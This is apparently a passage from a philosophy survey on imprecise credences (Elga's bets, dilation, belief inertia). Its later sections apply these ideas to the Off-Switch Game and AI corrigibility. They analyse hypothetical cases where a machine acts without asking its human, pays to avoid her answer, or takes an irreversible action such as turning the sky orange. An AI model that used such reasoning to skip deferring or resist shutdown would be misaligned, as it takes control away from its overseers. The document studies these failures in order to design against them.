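E-admissibility and maximality avoid arbitrary units by leaving the agent free to choose either B or L. But when the agent makes two choices in sequence, each can be permissible and the pair can still leave it worse off than it needed to be, according to every member of its set. New evidence causes a related problem, because it can widen a credence or fail to narrow it.

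### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that rational credences must be precise, using two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. A bookmaker offers them one right after the other:

- The bet against H loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- The bet on H wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The agent knows that both offers are coming, values every dollar equally and learns nothing about H in between. Its credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. A member with credence p values the bet against H at 15 − 25p dollars and the bet on H at 25p − 10:

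| The agent accepts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the bet against H | +12.50 | +2.50 | −5.00 |
| only the bet on H | −7.50 | +2.50 | +10.00 |
| both | +5.00 | +5.00 | +5.00 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a precise credence always accepts at least one bet, because it refuses the bet against H only if p is at least 0.6 and the bet on H only if p is at most 0.4. With the wide credence, each bet has positive expected value under some members and negative expected value under others, so E-admissibility allows the agent to refuse the first and then the second. An agent that refuses both gets nothing, although accepting both would have given it $5 whether or not H was true.

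Elga considers it obvious that a rational agent would not refuse both bets, and admits he has no further argument for this. He allows that two rational agents with the same evidence may have different credences, as long as each credence is precise.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that Elga values each bet separately, although the value of accepting the first depends on what the agent will do about the second. Elga's result survives this correction. Suppose the agent expects to accept the second bet with a chance of one half, whatever it does about the first. The second bet then adds the same amount to both options, so the member with p = 0.8 still prefers refusing the first bet, by $5. (Chandler's own proof uses two members that are certain about H. He says that the one certain that H is false favors refusing the first bet, but his figures make accepting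 better for that member, by 10 to −5. The member certain that H is true gives the result he needs.)

### The same loss with utilities

Mennen's agent can lose in a similar way. Suppose it holds L, the lottery with a 20% chance of C, and knows that it will receive two offers. It can first swap L for B, and then swap B for a lottery with a 19% chance of C. With k from 0.2 to 1, both swaps are between incomparable options:

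| Option | k = 0.2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L (20% chance of C) | 0.667 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| 19% chance of C | 0.633 | 1.14 |

If the agent makes both swaps, it has given up one percentage point of its chance of C for nothing. It is worse off under u1 (0.38 instead of 0.4) and under u2 (1.9 instead of 2), so no choice of scale could justify the result. An agent with a single k would not make both swaps, because the first requires k to be at most 0.6 and the second requires it to be at least 0.69.

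The loss is limited. The agent could swap back to B and then accept an 18% chance of C, and later a 17% chance, but it would refuse a 16% chance because B is better under every member when the chance is below 16.7%. An agent that allowed any positive k could lose more, since a series of swaps could take it from a chance of almost 50% to one just above 10%.

### Keeping later choices in line with earlier ones

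One way to prevent such losses is to let each choice narrow the set. An agent that refuses the bet against H would drop every member with p below 0.6 and then accept the bet on H. Elga objects that this changes the agent's beliefs without evidence. Under this rule, someone unsure about the weather who wore a rain poncho would have to become confident that it would rain, though she knows that her clothes don't affect the weather.

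The reply also works for an agent that has one true utility function but doesn't know which, because choosing B over L gives it no evidence that k is low. The reply is less convincing when the agent's values are indeterminate. A person torn between two careers may partly settle what she values by choosing one, and there was no earlier fact about her values that her choice could misrepresent.

Brian Weatherson's Caprice rule restricts the series of choices without changing the set. The agent may act on any member, but at least one member must support all the choices together. No p supports refusing both bets, and no k supports both swaps, so Caprice forbids both of these losing series. The agent may still refuse the bet on H when that is the only offer.

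Elga objects to Caprice with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused an earlier bet against H, Caprice requires her to accept a later bet on H. If nobody had offered her the earlier bet, Caprice would allow her to refuse the later one. Yet her beliefs about H and the possible gains and losses from the later bet are the same in both situations. A defender of Caprice has to say that an agent's past choices can matter even when they don't affect what it can now get.

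The rule also needs a limit on which choices it groups together. If it covered every choice in an agent's life, a single member of the agent's set would have to support them all, and the agent would behave as if it had been precise from the start. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, suggests that a defender could apply the rule only when the agent expects the whole series or sees the choices as parts of one larger action. The rule would then cover Elga's bets but might not cover two unrelated bets a year apart.

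Caprice conflicts with one attraction of sets, their ability to explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn. Suppose an agent pays a cent to bet on red instead of blue, and another cent to bet on "blue or yellow" instead of "red or yellow". If one draw settles both bets, together they pay exactly $1, leaving the agent with 98 cents. The two bets it turned down would also have paid exactly $1, at no cost. Caprice forbids this pair of choices, because the first requires the probability of blue to be at most 0.29 and the second requires it to be at least 0.31. So an agent cannot always pay to avoid ambiguity and also avoid certain losses. Seamus Bradley objects to newer rules discussed by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, because it is hard to justify aversion to ambiguity over time under any of them.

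The agent could also choose a complete plan before the first offer. The table of Elga's bets then shows four plans, and "neither" is $5 worse than "both" under every member. Each of the other three is best under some member, so the agent still has some choice among them. For Mennen's agent, keeping L is likewise better than making both swaps.

The difficulty comes when the agent has to carry out the plan. Sally may have planned to accept the bet on H after refusing the other, but if she doesn't mind breaking plans, Elga sees no reason for her to keep this one. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of resolute choice, the view that rational agents sometimes must follow their earlier plans, reply that agents who do so get more of what they want. An agent that could bind itself in advance would avoid this difficulty,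 but Chandler points out that rationality can't require an agent to have that option.

### Looking ahead

Chandler proposes a weaker version of Elga's principle that applies only when the agent can predict itself well enough. It requires the agent to accept at least one bet only if the agent knows its own credal set and is certain that its opinion of H won't change, that it will choose rationally at the second offer, and that it will remember what it did at the first.

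Γ-maximin satisfies this principle. If the agent has already accepted the bet against H, accepting the bet on H guarantees it $5, while the lower expectation of refusing is −$5, so it will accept. If it has refused the first bet, the lower expectation of accepting the second is −$7.50, so it will refuse. The agent can foresee this at the first offer, so it is in effect choosing between $5 and nothing, and it accepts both bets. According to Mahtani, Elga conceded this point in 2012 and criticized Γ-maximin on other grounds.

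E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance violate even the weaker principle. These rules may permit the agent either to accept or to reject the second offer, so it can't predict its choice by looking ahead.

Γ-maximin also protects Mennen's agent from the loss if the agent keeps the same scale throughout. With B fixed at 1, the agent swaps L for B and then refuses the 19% lottery. With C fixed at 1, the lower expectations are 0.2 for L, 0.167 for B and 0.19 for the lottery. The agent can foresee that it would swap B for the lottery, so it keeps L. If the agent fixed B at 1 for the first offer and C at 1 for the second, it could make both swaps and incur the loss.

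Mahtani doubts that an agent with imprecise credences can usually predict its own choices. She considers bets that pay $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day. Someone whose credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8 will reliably buy such a bet for 5 cents and reliably refuse it at 90 cents. At 45 cents, this person might decide on a whim. If the betting slips blew away and the bookmaker repeated the offer five minutes later, they might decide differently despite having the same evidence and preferences.

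Mahtani regards this instability as typical of the cases that make imprecise credences attractive. She therefore wants a rule that generally allows unstable betting but still forbids refusing both of Elga's bets. Γ-maximin doesn't allow enough instability, since it settles almost every choice. Caprice and planning could meet both requirements, but Elga's objections to them still apply. Elga's own view also has a problem. If precise credences bring stable betting, nearly everyone is irrational. If they don't, it is unclear why a rational person with precise credences would never refuse both bets.

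Her argument is strongest as a description of people. An agent that did follow Γ-maximin could predict its own choices. But someone who uses sets because the evidence doesn't settle the matter has reason to be uneasy about a rule that settles it anyway.

### Accepting the loss

Levi accepts that a rational agent may refuse both bets. In his view, several probability distributions are permissible at each offer, and the agent need not use the same one twice, because requiring that would make its judgments too rigid over time. Similarly, in response to a definition of a coward as someone who won't take either side of a bet at generous odds, the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld says that cowards may be rational.

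This position is easier to accept when time passes between the choices. Mahtani reports Moss's view that refusing both bets need not be irrational if the agent genuinely changes its mind in between, perhaps after some effort. Similarly, someone might swap L for B one year and B for the 19% lottery several years later. Each swap could reflect her opinion of B at the time, even though together they lowered her chance of C.

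It is harder to accept in Elga's case, where the agent knows in advance that both offers are coming and has no new thoughts between them. Levi's rule permits the loss but doesn't require it, so the agent can still accept both bets. But the rule gives the agent no reason to accept either one when it is offered. The same is true of Mennen's agent and its two swaps.

### How evidence can widen a credence

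In the example with $10, $20 and $40, hearing whether the envelope held $20 left the player undecided, whatever the answer was. The simplest case of dilation uses a fair coin. Let X be the event that the coin lands heads, and let Y be an unrelated event about which the agent knows nothing, so the agent's credence in Y runs from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether each event happened tells the agent only whether they match, meaning that both happened or neither did.

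For a member that gives Y a probability of y, the probability of a match is ½ × y + ½ × (1 − y) = ½. The probability that X and Y both happened is ½ × y, so

P(X | match) = (½ × y)/½ = y

P(X | no match) = (½ × (1 − y))/½ = 1 − y.

| Credence in Y | Credence in X before | After "match" | After "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

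All the members begin with a credence of ½ in X. After either answer, their credences in X cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the agent hears "match", X happened exactly if Y did, so the agent is now as ignorant about X as it was about Y. That makes the result less strange than it first appears. Still, the agent knows beforehand that its credence in X will widen whichever answer it gets, which is awkward.

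Mennen's agent can lose a clear preference in a similar way, even though its uncertainty is about scales. Suppose a fair coin has decided whether the agent holds B or L. Before seeing the result, the agent can exchange whichever it holds for the other and receive a bonus worth 0.01 at every k. It should accept, because it would still have an even chance of holding B or L and would also get the bonus. Once it has seen the result, B and L are incomparable even with the bonus, so it may refuse the exchange and miss the bonus.

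### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent with a precise credence. Bradley and Steele illustrate this with two urns, one containing ten black marbles and the other ten white ones. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, so without evidence its expected gain is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. If the agent can first learn which urn will be used, it will bet only if the urn is the black one, and its expected gain is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5.

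For the general proof, let V(a | E) be the expected utility of option a after the agent learns E. If it learns first, it can choose the best option for each E. Otherwise it has to choose one option for all of them. The theorem follows because

the sum over E of P(E) × [the highest V(a | E)] ≥ the highest value, over a, of [the sum over E of P(E) × V(a | E)].

An average of the highest values can't be less than the highest average. The proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and updates its credences by conditionalization, adopting its earlier probabilities conditional on the evidence. The evidence must also leave the utilities of the outcomes unchanged, so the ending of a novel that someone is reading does not count as free. The theorem concerns averages, so a particular piece of evidence can still lower the agent's expected utility. An agent that learns that the marble comes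 from the white urn expects 0, down from 1.

### Paying to avoid evidence

The same bet on X, the fair coin, wins 3 if X happens and loses 1 otherwise, so its expected value is exactly 1 under every member. After "match", its expected value under a member with credence y in Y is 3y − (1 − y) = 4y − 1, which ranges from −1 to 3. The range is the same after "no match".

A Γ-maximin agent will therefore refuse the bet after either answer, because refusing is worth 0. If it doesn't hear the answer, it will accept the bet, which is worth 1. It should therefore be willing to give up any amount below 1 to avoid hearing the answer, even though the answer is free.

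An agent that followed any single member throughout would not pay this. With y = 0.9, it would bet after "match" and refuse after "no match", for an average of ½ × 2.6 + ½ × 0 = 1.3. With y between 0.25 and 0.75, it would bet after either answer, for an average of 1. The evidence is harmful only because the imprecise agent foresees that its later choice will follow the most pessimistic member.

The plan to hear the answer and then bet regardless has a lower expectation of 1, the highest of any available plan. But once the agent has heard the answer, under Γ-maximin it should not bet. An agent is dynamically consistent if it is still willing to carry out the plan it judged best at the start, so Γ-maximin makes the agent dynamically inconsistent here. As with Elga's bets, planning would solve the problem if the agent could be relied on to follow its plan.

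Imprecise beliefs can conflict with the value of evidence. Bradley and Steele respond by preferring rules that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require it to. They prove that a very permissive rule, which excludes only dominated options, never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence. They note that earlier work shows no rule for imprecise beliefs can do better.

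In the example, a permissive agent may bet after either answer. If it expects to bet, it has no reason to pay to avoid learning the answer. If it thinks it might refuse, it may pay. A rule that allows paying is better than one that requires it, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks paying for ignorance is plainly foolish.

Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, looks for another sense in which agents with imprecise credences value evidence. He proves that, under certain conditions, they defer to their better-informed future selves. This may explain why such an agent can respect evidence in general, but an agent that pays a dollar to avoid evidence still loses the dollar.

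### Belief inertia

Evidence can also fail to narrow an imprecise credence, which philosophers call belief inertia. *Bayesian Variations* (Vallinder 2018) gives the example of an agent that knows nothing about a coin's bias and includes every possible prior over the bias in its set. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the coin looks very close to fair, yet the agent's credence that the next toss will land heads still runs from 0 to 1.

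Each member may be learning even though the set is not. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, uses a family of priors with two parameters. The starting credence in heads is γ, and λ measures how stubborn the prior is. After h heads in n tosses, the credence in heads is

(γλ + h)/(λ + n).

The prior behaves as if the agent had already seen λ tosses, a fraction γ of them heads. For γ = 0.9 and 500 heads in 1,000 tosses:

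| λ | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.504 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.896 |

Each of these priors would eventually approach the true chance. But if λ has no upper limit, then after any number of tosses the set still contains priors that have hardly moved.

Vallinder proves that removing priors that start near 0 or 1 is not enough. If the starting credences fill an interval such as 0.1 to 0.9, then for every value in it and every finite run of tosses, some prior that starts within the interval will end at that value, so the agent's range of credences never becomes narrower than it was at the start.

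Bradley puts a ceiling on λ instead. If the ceiling is s and γ can be anything between 0 and 1, the credence after n tosses runs from

h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s).

Before any tosses, the agent's probabilities for heads on the next toss cover the whole range from 0 to 1. How far this range narrows depends on s, which sets how slowly the priors respond to evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range is 0.495 to 0.505 if s is 10, and 0.25 to 0.75 if s is 1,000. So an agent can start with no opinion about the next toss and still learn, as long as it excludes the priors that respond most slowly to evidence.

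Joyce argues that an agent's set of credence functions should contain every one that is compatible with the evidence. Vallinder objects that, before any evidence, this leaves the agent's credence in almost every claim about the world spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Observing that a coin is symmetrical narrows the agent's credence in heads only if the agent already knows that the coin's size and the time of day don't affect how it lands. That knowledge depends on physical theories, and the agent's credences in those are spread just as widely.

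Bradley replies that total ignorance should prevent learning. In ordinary cases, he thinks the ceiling depends on how much risk of error the agent will accept. Evidence alone does not determine the ceiling, so Joyce's argument can't fully settle which priors belong in the set. The choice of ceiling matters less as evidence accumulates. After a million tosses, half of them heads, ceilings of 10 and 1,000 both give intervals within about 0.001 of one half.

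The width of the interval for k matters for the same reason. Suppose Mennen's agent gets evidence about which utility function is correct. L is better when k times the odds of u2 against u1 is above 0.6. If k ranges from 0.2 to 1, B is better at every k once the credence in u2 falls below 0.375, and L is better at every k once it rises above 0.75. But if k can be any positive number, k times the odds can also be any positive number, even after the update. The agent then has no settled preference between B and L until it is certain which function is correct.

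### Simulated players

Inertia raises the practical question of how imprecise agents perform while they are still learning. In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) compared algorithms for standard and imprecise Bayesianism in a simulated version of a classic decision problem. They focused on short-run performance, which earlier research had neglected. The imprecise algorithms did worse, and Radzvilas and his co-authors attribute this to the same features that let sets represent ambiguity. They conclude that one must decide how much decision-making performance to give up for a better representation of ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a summary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, they add that this tension goes far beyond inertia.

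An agent whose set of credences responds to evidence can still miss out on gains early on, as a simple calculation separate from their model shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and before each toss an agent can pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 on heads. Each bet gains 20 cents on average. Suppose also that the agent follows Γ-maximin with Bradley's set and a ceiling of 10, and that heads make up 70% of the tosses at every stage. After n tosses, the agent's lowest credence in heads is 0.7n/(n + 10), which exceeds one half only when n is above 25. By then the agent has turned down about $5 in expected gains. A precise agent that started at one half would have begun betting almost at once.

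The precise agent would also bet early on a coin that had merely started with a lucky run of heads, so caution sometimes helps. Which agent does better depends on the prices, the coins and the decision rule, so a result from one decision problem can't show which is better in all of them. Changing the formalism may not avoid the dilemma. In *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues tested Dempster–Shafer theory, another well-known framework for reasoning under ambiguity, with a model designed to isolate the difference between the two updating methods. They found that Dempster–Shafer theory faces the same dilemma.

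## When a machine unsure of its reward should defer to a human

An agent that follows Γ-maximin may give up some utility to avoid free evidence, which Good's theorem rules out for an agent with a precise credence. This could matter for a machine that doesn't know its own reward function, which scores outcomes as a utility function does for a person. If the machine is supposed to want what a human wants, the human's attempt to switch it off is evidence that the machine has chosen badly.

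Researchers study such machines with assistance games. As the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), the human and the machine share a goal, but only the human knows what it is, and the machine has to learn about it through their interactions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) represents the goal as a reward function that depends on a parameter only the human observes. Both players know the prior over this parameter, and the machine updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the human's actions.

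### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A machine is considering an action whose utility to a human is U. She knows U and the machine doesn't. The machine has three options:

- Act without asking, which yields U.
- Do nothing, which yields 0. (The machine switches itself off.)
- Defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human decide. If she approves, the result is U. If she refuses, she switches the machine off and the result is 0.

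Stuart Russell, who helped to devise the game, illustrates it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with a hotel booking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells the example with a machine called Rob and a human called Alice. Rob can book Alice an expensive hotel and thinks that its utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel, and its average utility to her is then 30. She approves in these cases and refuses in the others, so deferring is worth

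0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Asking helps because Alice's answer depends on what she wants. If she approved at random with probability p, deferring would be worth only 10p, which is at most 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine can normally ignore uncertainty about its reward function. If it has no way to learn more, it behaves exactly as if it were sure of the average of the candidate functions. An off switch changes this when a human uses it for good reasons, because the machine can then learn from her decision.

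### A human who never errs

Suppose that Alice approves exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. This is never less than Rob would get by booking or by doing nothing, so for every member m of a set of priors over U,

Eₘ[max(U, 0)] ≥ Eₘ[U] and Eₘ[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.

Both inequalities are strict if the member gives some probability to Alice liking the hotel and some to her disliking it. If every member does so, E-admissibility, maximality, Γ-maximin and minimax regret all require Rob to defer, as they would with a single prior. If one member is certain that Alice will like the hotel, booking and deferring tie under that member, so E-admissibility also permits booking without asking, though every rule still permits deferring.

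The proof assumes that all the possible values of U share one scale, but the result holds without that assumption. If Rob is unsure which of several utility functions is Alice's, deferring is at least as good as either alternative under each of them, and multiplying one of the functions by a positive number doesn't change this.

### A human who sometimes errs

Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether she would like the hotel or not. The cases in which she would like it contribute 0.6 × 30 = 18 if she always approves, and the cases in which she would dislike it contribute 0.4 × (−20) = −8 if she always approves. Deferring is therefore worth

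18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e.

Booking without asking is better once e exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human approves with probability

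1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, Alice would refuse a hotel worth 10 to her about 27% of the time, but one worth 50 less than 1% of the time. She would err in about 14% of cases overall, and deferring would be worth about 16.5. If she erred at the same overall rate regardless of the stakes, it would be worth only about 14.4.

They also derive a formula for the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options, when the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

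σ² × (average slope of the approval probability) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with U. A correction is a human decision that goes against the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and the human's answers closely track what she wants. The second is large when the machine has a strong opinion and the human often overrules it.

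In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing good actions to propose, so designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible.

### Imprecise beliefs about the human

Neither Russell's example nor Neth's gives Rob a set of priors. The extension that follows is new. Suppose that Rob's credal set also contains a prior on which U is equally likely to be anything from −60 to 40. Booking is then worth −10, and deferring is worth

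0.4 × 20 × (1 − e) − 0.6 × 30 × e = 8 − 26e.

Suppose also that Rob knows only that e is between 0.1 and 0.4:

| Prior for U | e | Book | Do nothing | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | **15.4** |
| −40 to 60 | 0.4 | **10** | 0 | 7.6 |
| −60 to 40 | 0.1 | −10 | 0 | **5.4** |
| −60 to 40 | 0.4 | −10 | **0** | −2.4 |

Each option is best in at least one row, so E-admissibility permits all three, including booking without asking. The lower expectations are −10 for booking, 0 for doing nothing and −2.4 for deferring, so under Γ-maximin Rob does nothing. Under minimax regret he defers, because deferring falls short of the best option by at most 2.4, while booking and doing nothing can each fall short by 15.4.

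A Bayesian machine that gave the two priors equal weight would value both booking and doing nothing at 0, and deferring at 13 − 26e. It would therefore ask Alice at any error rate from 0.1 to 0.4.

The rules diverge because Rob can't tell whether Alice's e is above or below 0.31. If he knew it was below, deferring would be best under both priors, so disagreement about the hotel isn't enough to cause this difficulty.

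Doing nothing is at least a safe failure when the human might hate the alternative. But Γ-maximin can also make a machine act without asking. Suppose Rob uses only the first prior, with e still between 0.1 and 0.4. The lower expectation is 10 for booking and 7.6 for deferring, so Rob books the hotel without asking Alice. If Rob instead put e at exactly 0.25, it would value deferring at 11.5 and ask her. Rob is more willing to act on its own under Γ-maximin because the rule's caution about Alice's judgment lowers the value of deferring.

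Scale factors matter again once the human can err. Suppose that Rob has a credence of 0.6 in a utility function on which the hotel is worth 30 to Alice, and 0.4 in one on which it is worth −20. If Alice errs with probability e = 0.35, booking is worth 10 and deferring 8.9. If Rob doubles the scale of the second function, booking is worth 2 and deferring 6.1, so he should defer instead.

### Neth's two reasons for doubt

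Neth argues that a machine may fail to defer either because it doesn't value learning or because it can't be sure of learning what the human really wants.

According to the argument about misleading signals, a sufficiently confident machine won't ask, however small the error rate. Suppose Rob is more confident than before and thinks U is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is then worth 40. If Alice never errs, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should ask even though he is 90% sure she would approve. But her answer could be misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If this happens with probability e, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, and Rob should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

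This happens even if Rob meets all the conditions of Good's theorem. The theorem covers an agent that can still choose after it gets the evidence, whereas a machine that defers has to accept the human's decision. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel even after Alice refused if it could hear her answer and then decide for itself.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore Alice when she is probably mistaken, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a reward function correctly, and specifying the right prior over human preferences may be just as hard. In another example from Russell, a machine considers a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, it may go ahead without asking. Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic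 if the action is irreversible, and that people mislead each other about their preferences too often for such failures to be negligible.

Neth mentions that a machine might not value learning if it follows a decision theory that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or if it doubts that it will update correctly. That doubt is reasonable, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth discusses imprecise credences in only one paragraph and two notes, without working through an example. A machine with such credences is not guaranteed to value learning about human preferences. Designers could decide not to build such machines, but Neth replies that many people are averse to ambiguity themselves and might want machines to share this attitude.

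The hotel example can supply the missing case. Suppose that Rob uses the prior from −40 to 60, follows Γ-maximin and is free to ignore Alice's answer, and that her error rate is again between 0.1 and 0.4. If she approves, booking has a positive expected value at every error rate, so Rob will book. If she refuses, booking is worth about −13 at an error rate of 0.1 and 5 at 0.4, so Rob will do nothing. Rob can foresee that it will follow her answer either way, which has a lowest expected value of 7.6. Booking at once is worth 10, so Rob would give up any amount less than 2.4 to avoid hearing her answer. If Rob instead used any single error rate in the range, listening would be worth at least 10.

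This aversion depends on Alice's errors. In the original game, her answer settles whether the hotel is better than nothing, so dilation does not occur and a set of priors gives Rob no reason to avoid asking. Neth's concern about imprecise credences therefore applies to the game only if Alice's signals are unreliable.

Missing information can have a similar effect to errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a human and a machine that may each observe only part of the situation. The machine always has an incentive to defer if the human knows everything the machine knows, but has none if the machine knows everything the human knows. In some cases between these extremes, the machine defers less when the human learns more or when the machine itself knows less.

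### Humans with incomplete preferences

Very little research combines assistance games with imprecision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the machine a single distribution over U, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives both players the same prior. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a second machine but keeps the Bayesian framework. No published analysis of the Off-Switch Game seems to give the machine a set of priors. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested looking for strategies that work against a class of human policies, which could include a range of error rates.

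The closest work concerns humans with incomplete preferences. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the machine learn the human's utilities from a record of her choices. In 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone choices each, a machine that kept only its best estimate of her utility function never deferred, while machines that kept a probability distribution over the function sometimes did.

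The same three researchers develop the argument in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Suppose a human with two utility functions has to choose between options she finds incomparable. She may weigh the functions differently each time and so reverse her choice. The machine treats the reversal as an error, and if it is certain about her utilities, it will not defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues think the preference data used to train language models has this flaw, because people comparing two answers usually have to pick one.

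Their remedy is to let the human report that two options are incomparable. The machine then learns several utility functions and compares its own options by maximality or E-admissibility. They conclude that no option dominates deferring if the human never errs. If she errs and the machine is certain about her utilities, some other option always dominates deferring. If she errs and the machine is uncertain about them, whether another option dominates deferring depends on the case. They add that these results hold when one action is better than another, and that otherwise the machine remains undecided.

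This restriction matters. Suppose Rob thinks a proposal is equally likely to change Alice's two utilities by +5 and −1 or by −1 and +5. Either way, she finds the proposal and the status quo incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she then keeps the status quo, so deferring gains nothing under either utility. Acting has an expected gain of ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2 under both. A machine that averages each utility over the two possibilities will therefore act without asking, even though Alice never errs. The earlier proof fails because her refusal no longer means that acting would be worse for her.

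Benavoli and colleagues also reply to the objection that machines should use sets of probabilities. They think the objection confuses how a machine learns with what it learns, since a machine with a single prior can learn that a human's preferences are incomplete. They demonstrate this with a simulated human who has two utility functions. However, they don't explain in their reply where the single prior should come from. In their earlier paper, they assume that the human and the machine both know the prior, admit that this is unlikely in practice, and leave the effects of choosing a different prior to future work.

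*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to make a more basic objection. If some human values are incommensurable, there is no true utility function for the machine to estimate, and an assistance game treats indeterminate values as if they were merely unknown. Learning several utility functions for one person partly answers this objection, but the machine still needs a prior over what those functions are.

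Designers could also try to make a machine accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues propose that the machine should rank its options first by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction, and consider its task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for compliance wouldn't be enough, because a machine with many tasks could gain more than the bonus by staying on. They think strict priority suits shutdown because the instruction is clear. A similar priority for "do not kill" might stop a machine from driving at all, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise relies on a small set of utilities that the designers specify, and offers a proof that they suffice in a version of the game with partial information.

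With strict priority, a machine doesn't need to estimate how often the human is wrong before it obeys an order to shut down, although Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human makes no mistakes about the order itself. Without such an order, as when Rob is deciding whether to ask about the hotel, the machine's choice still depends on its prior and on how much it trusts the human's answer.

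## Planning and learning with sets of reward functions

Rob has one decision to make about the hotel, but most machines have to make many decisions in a row. Researchers use sets to plan such sequences in two ways. Some give the machine several candidate reward functions and assume it knows how its actions affect the world. Others give it one known reward function and a set of hypotheses about the world. Both groups often have the machine choose the plan with the best worst case, but only a machine with several reward functions has the same problem of scale as Mennen's agent.

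### Finding the best worst case

The standard model of a series of decisions is a Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the probability of starting in each state. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

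Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted in the same way, and let r(s, a) be the expected reward for doing so. Then

value = the sum, over all states and actions, of f(s, a) × r(s, a).

If the machine knows the transition probabilities, f depends only on the policy. The value is therefore linear in the reward function, which makes worst-case planning easy. Given candidates r₁, r₂, …, the machine looks for frequencies f and a number t that

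maximize t, subject to t ≤ the sum of f(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a) for every candidate rᵢ.

Linear equations and inequalities also determine which frequencies a policy can produce. The whole problem is thus a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large.

One of Grand-Clément's examples has a single state and two actions, here called left and right. Left earns a reward of 1 under r₁ and 0 under r₂, and right does the reverse. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of steps is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the machine goes left with probability x at each step, the policy is worth 10x under r₁ and 10(1 − x) under r₂. The highest worst-case value is 5, at x = 1/2, whereas a machine that always went the same way could get 0.

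When there are finitely many candidates, a linear program can also find the policy with the smallest worst regret. In the example, the answer is again x = 1/2. Neither rule passes the rescaling test, and doubling r₂ moves their answers in opposite directions:

| Change to r₂ | Chance of left, best worst case | Chance of left, minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| double both rewards | 2/3 | 1/3 |
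| add 1 to both rewards | 1 | 1/2 |

After the doubling, it takes fewer steps to the right to reach a given value under r₂, so the worst-case rule goes right less often. Minimax regret goes right more often, because each step to the left now loses twice as much reward under r₂.

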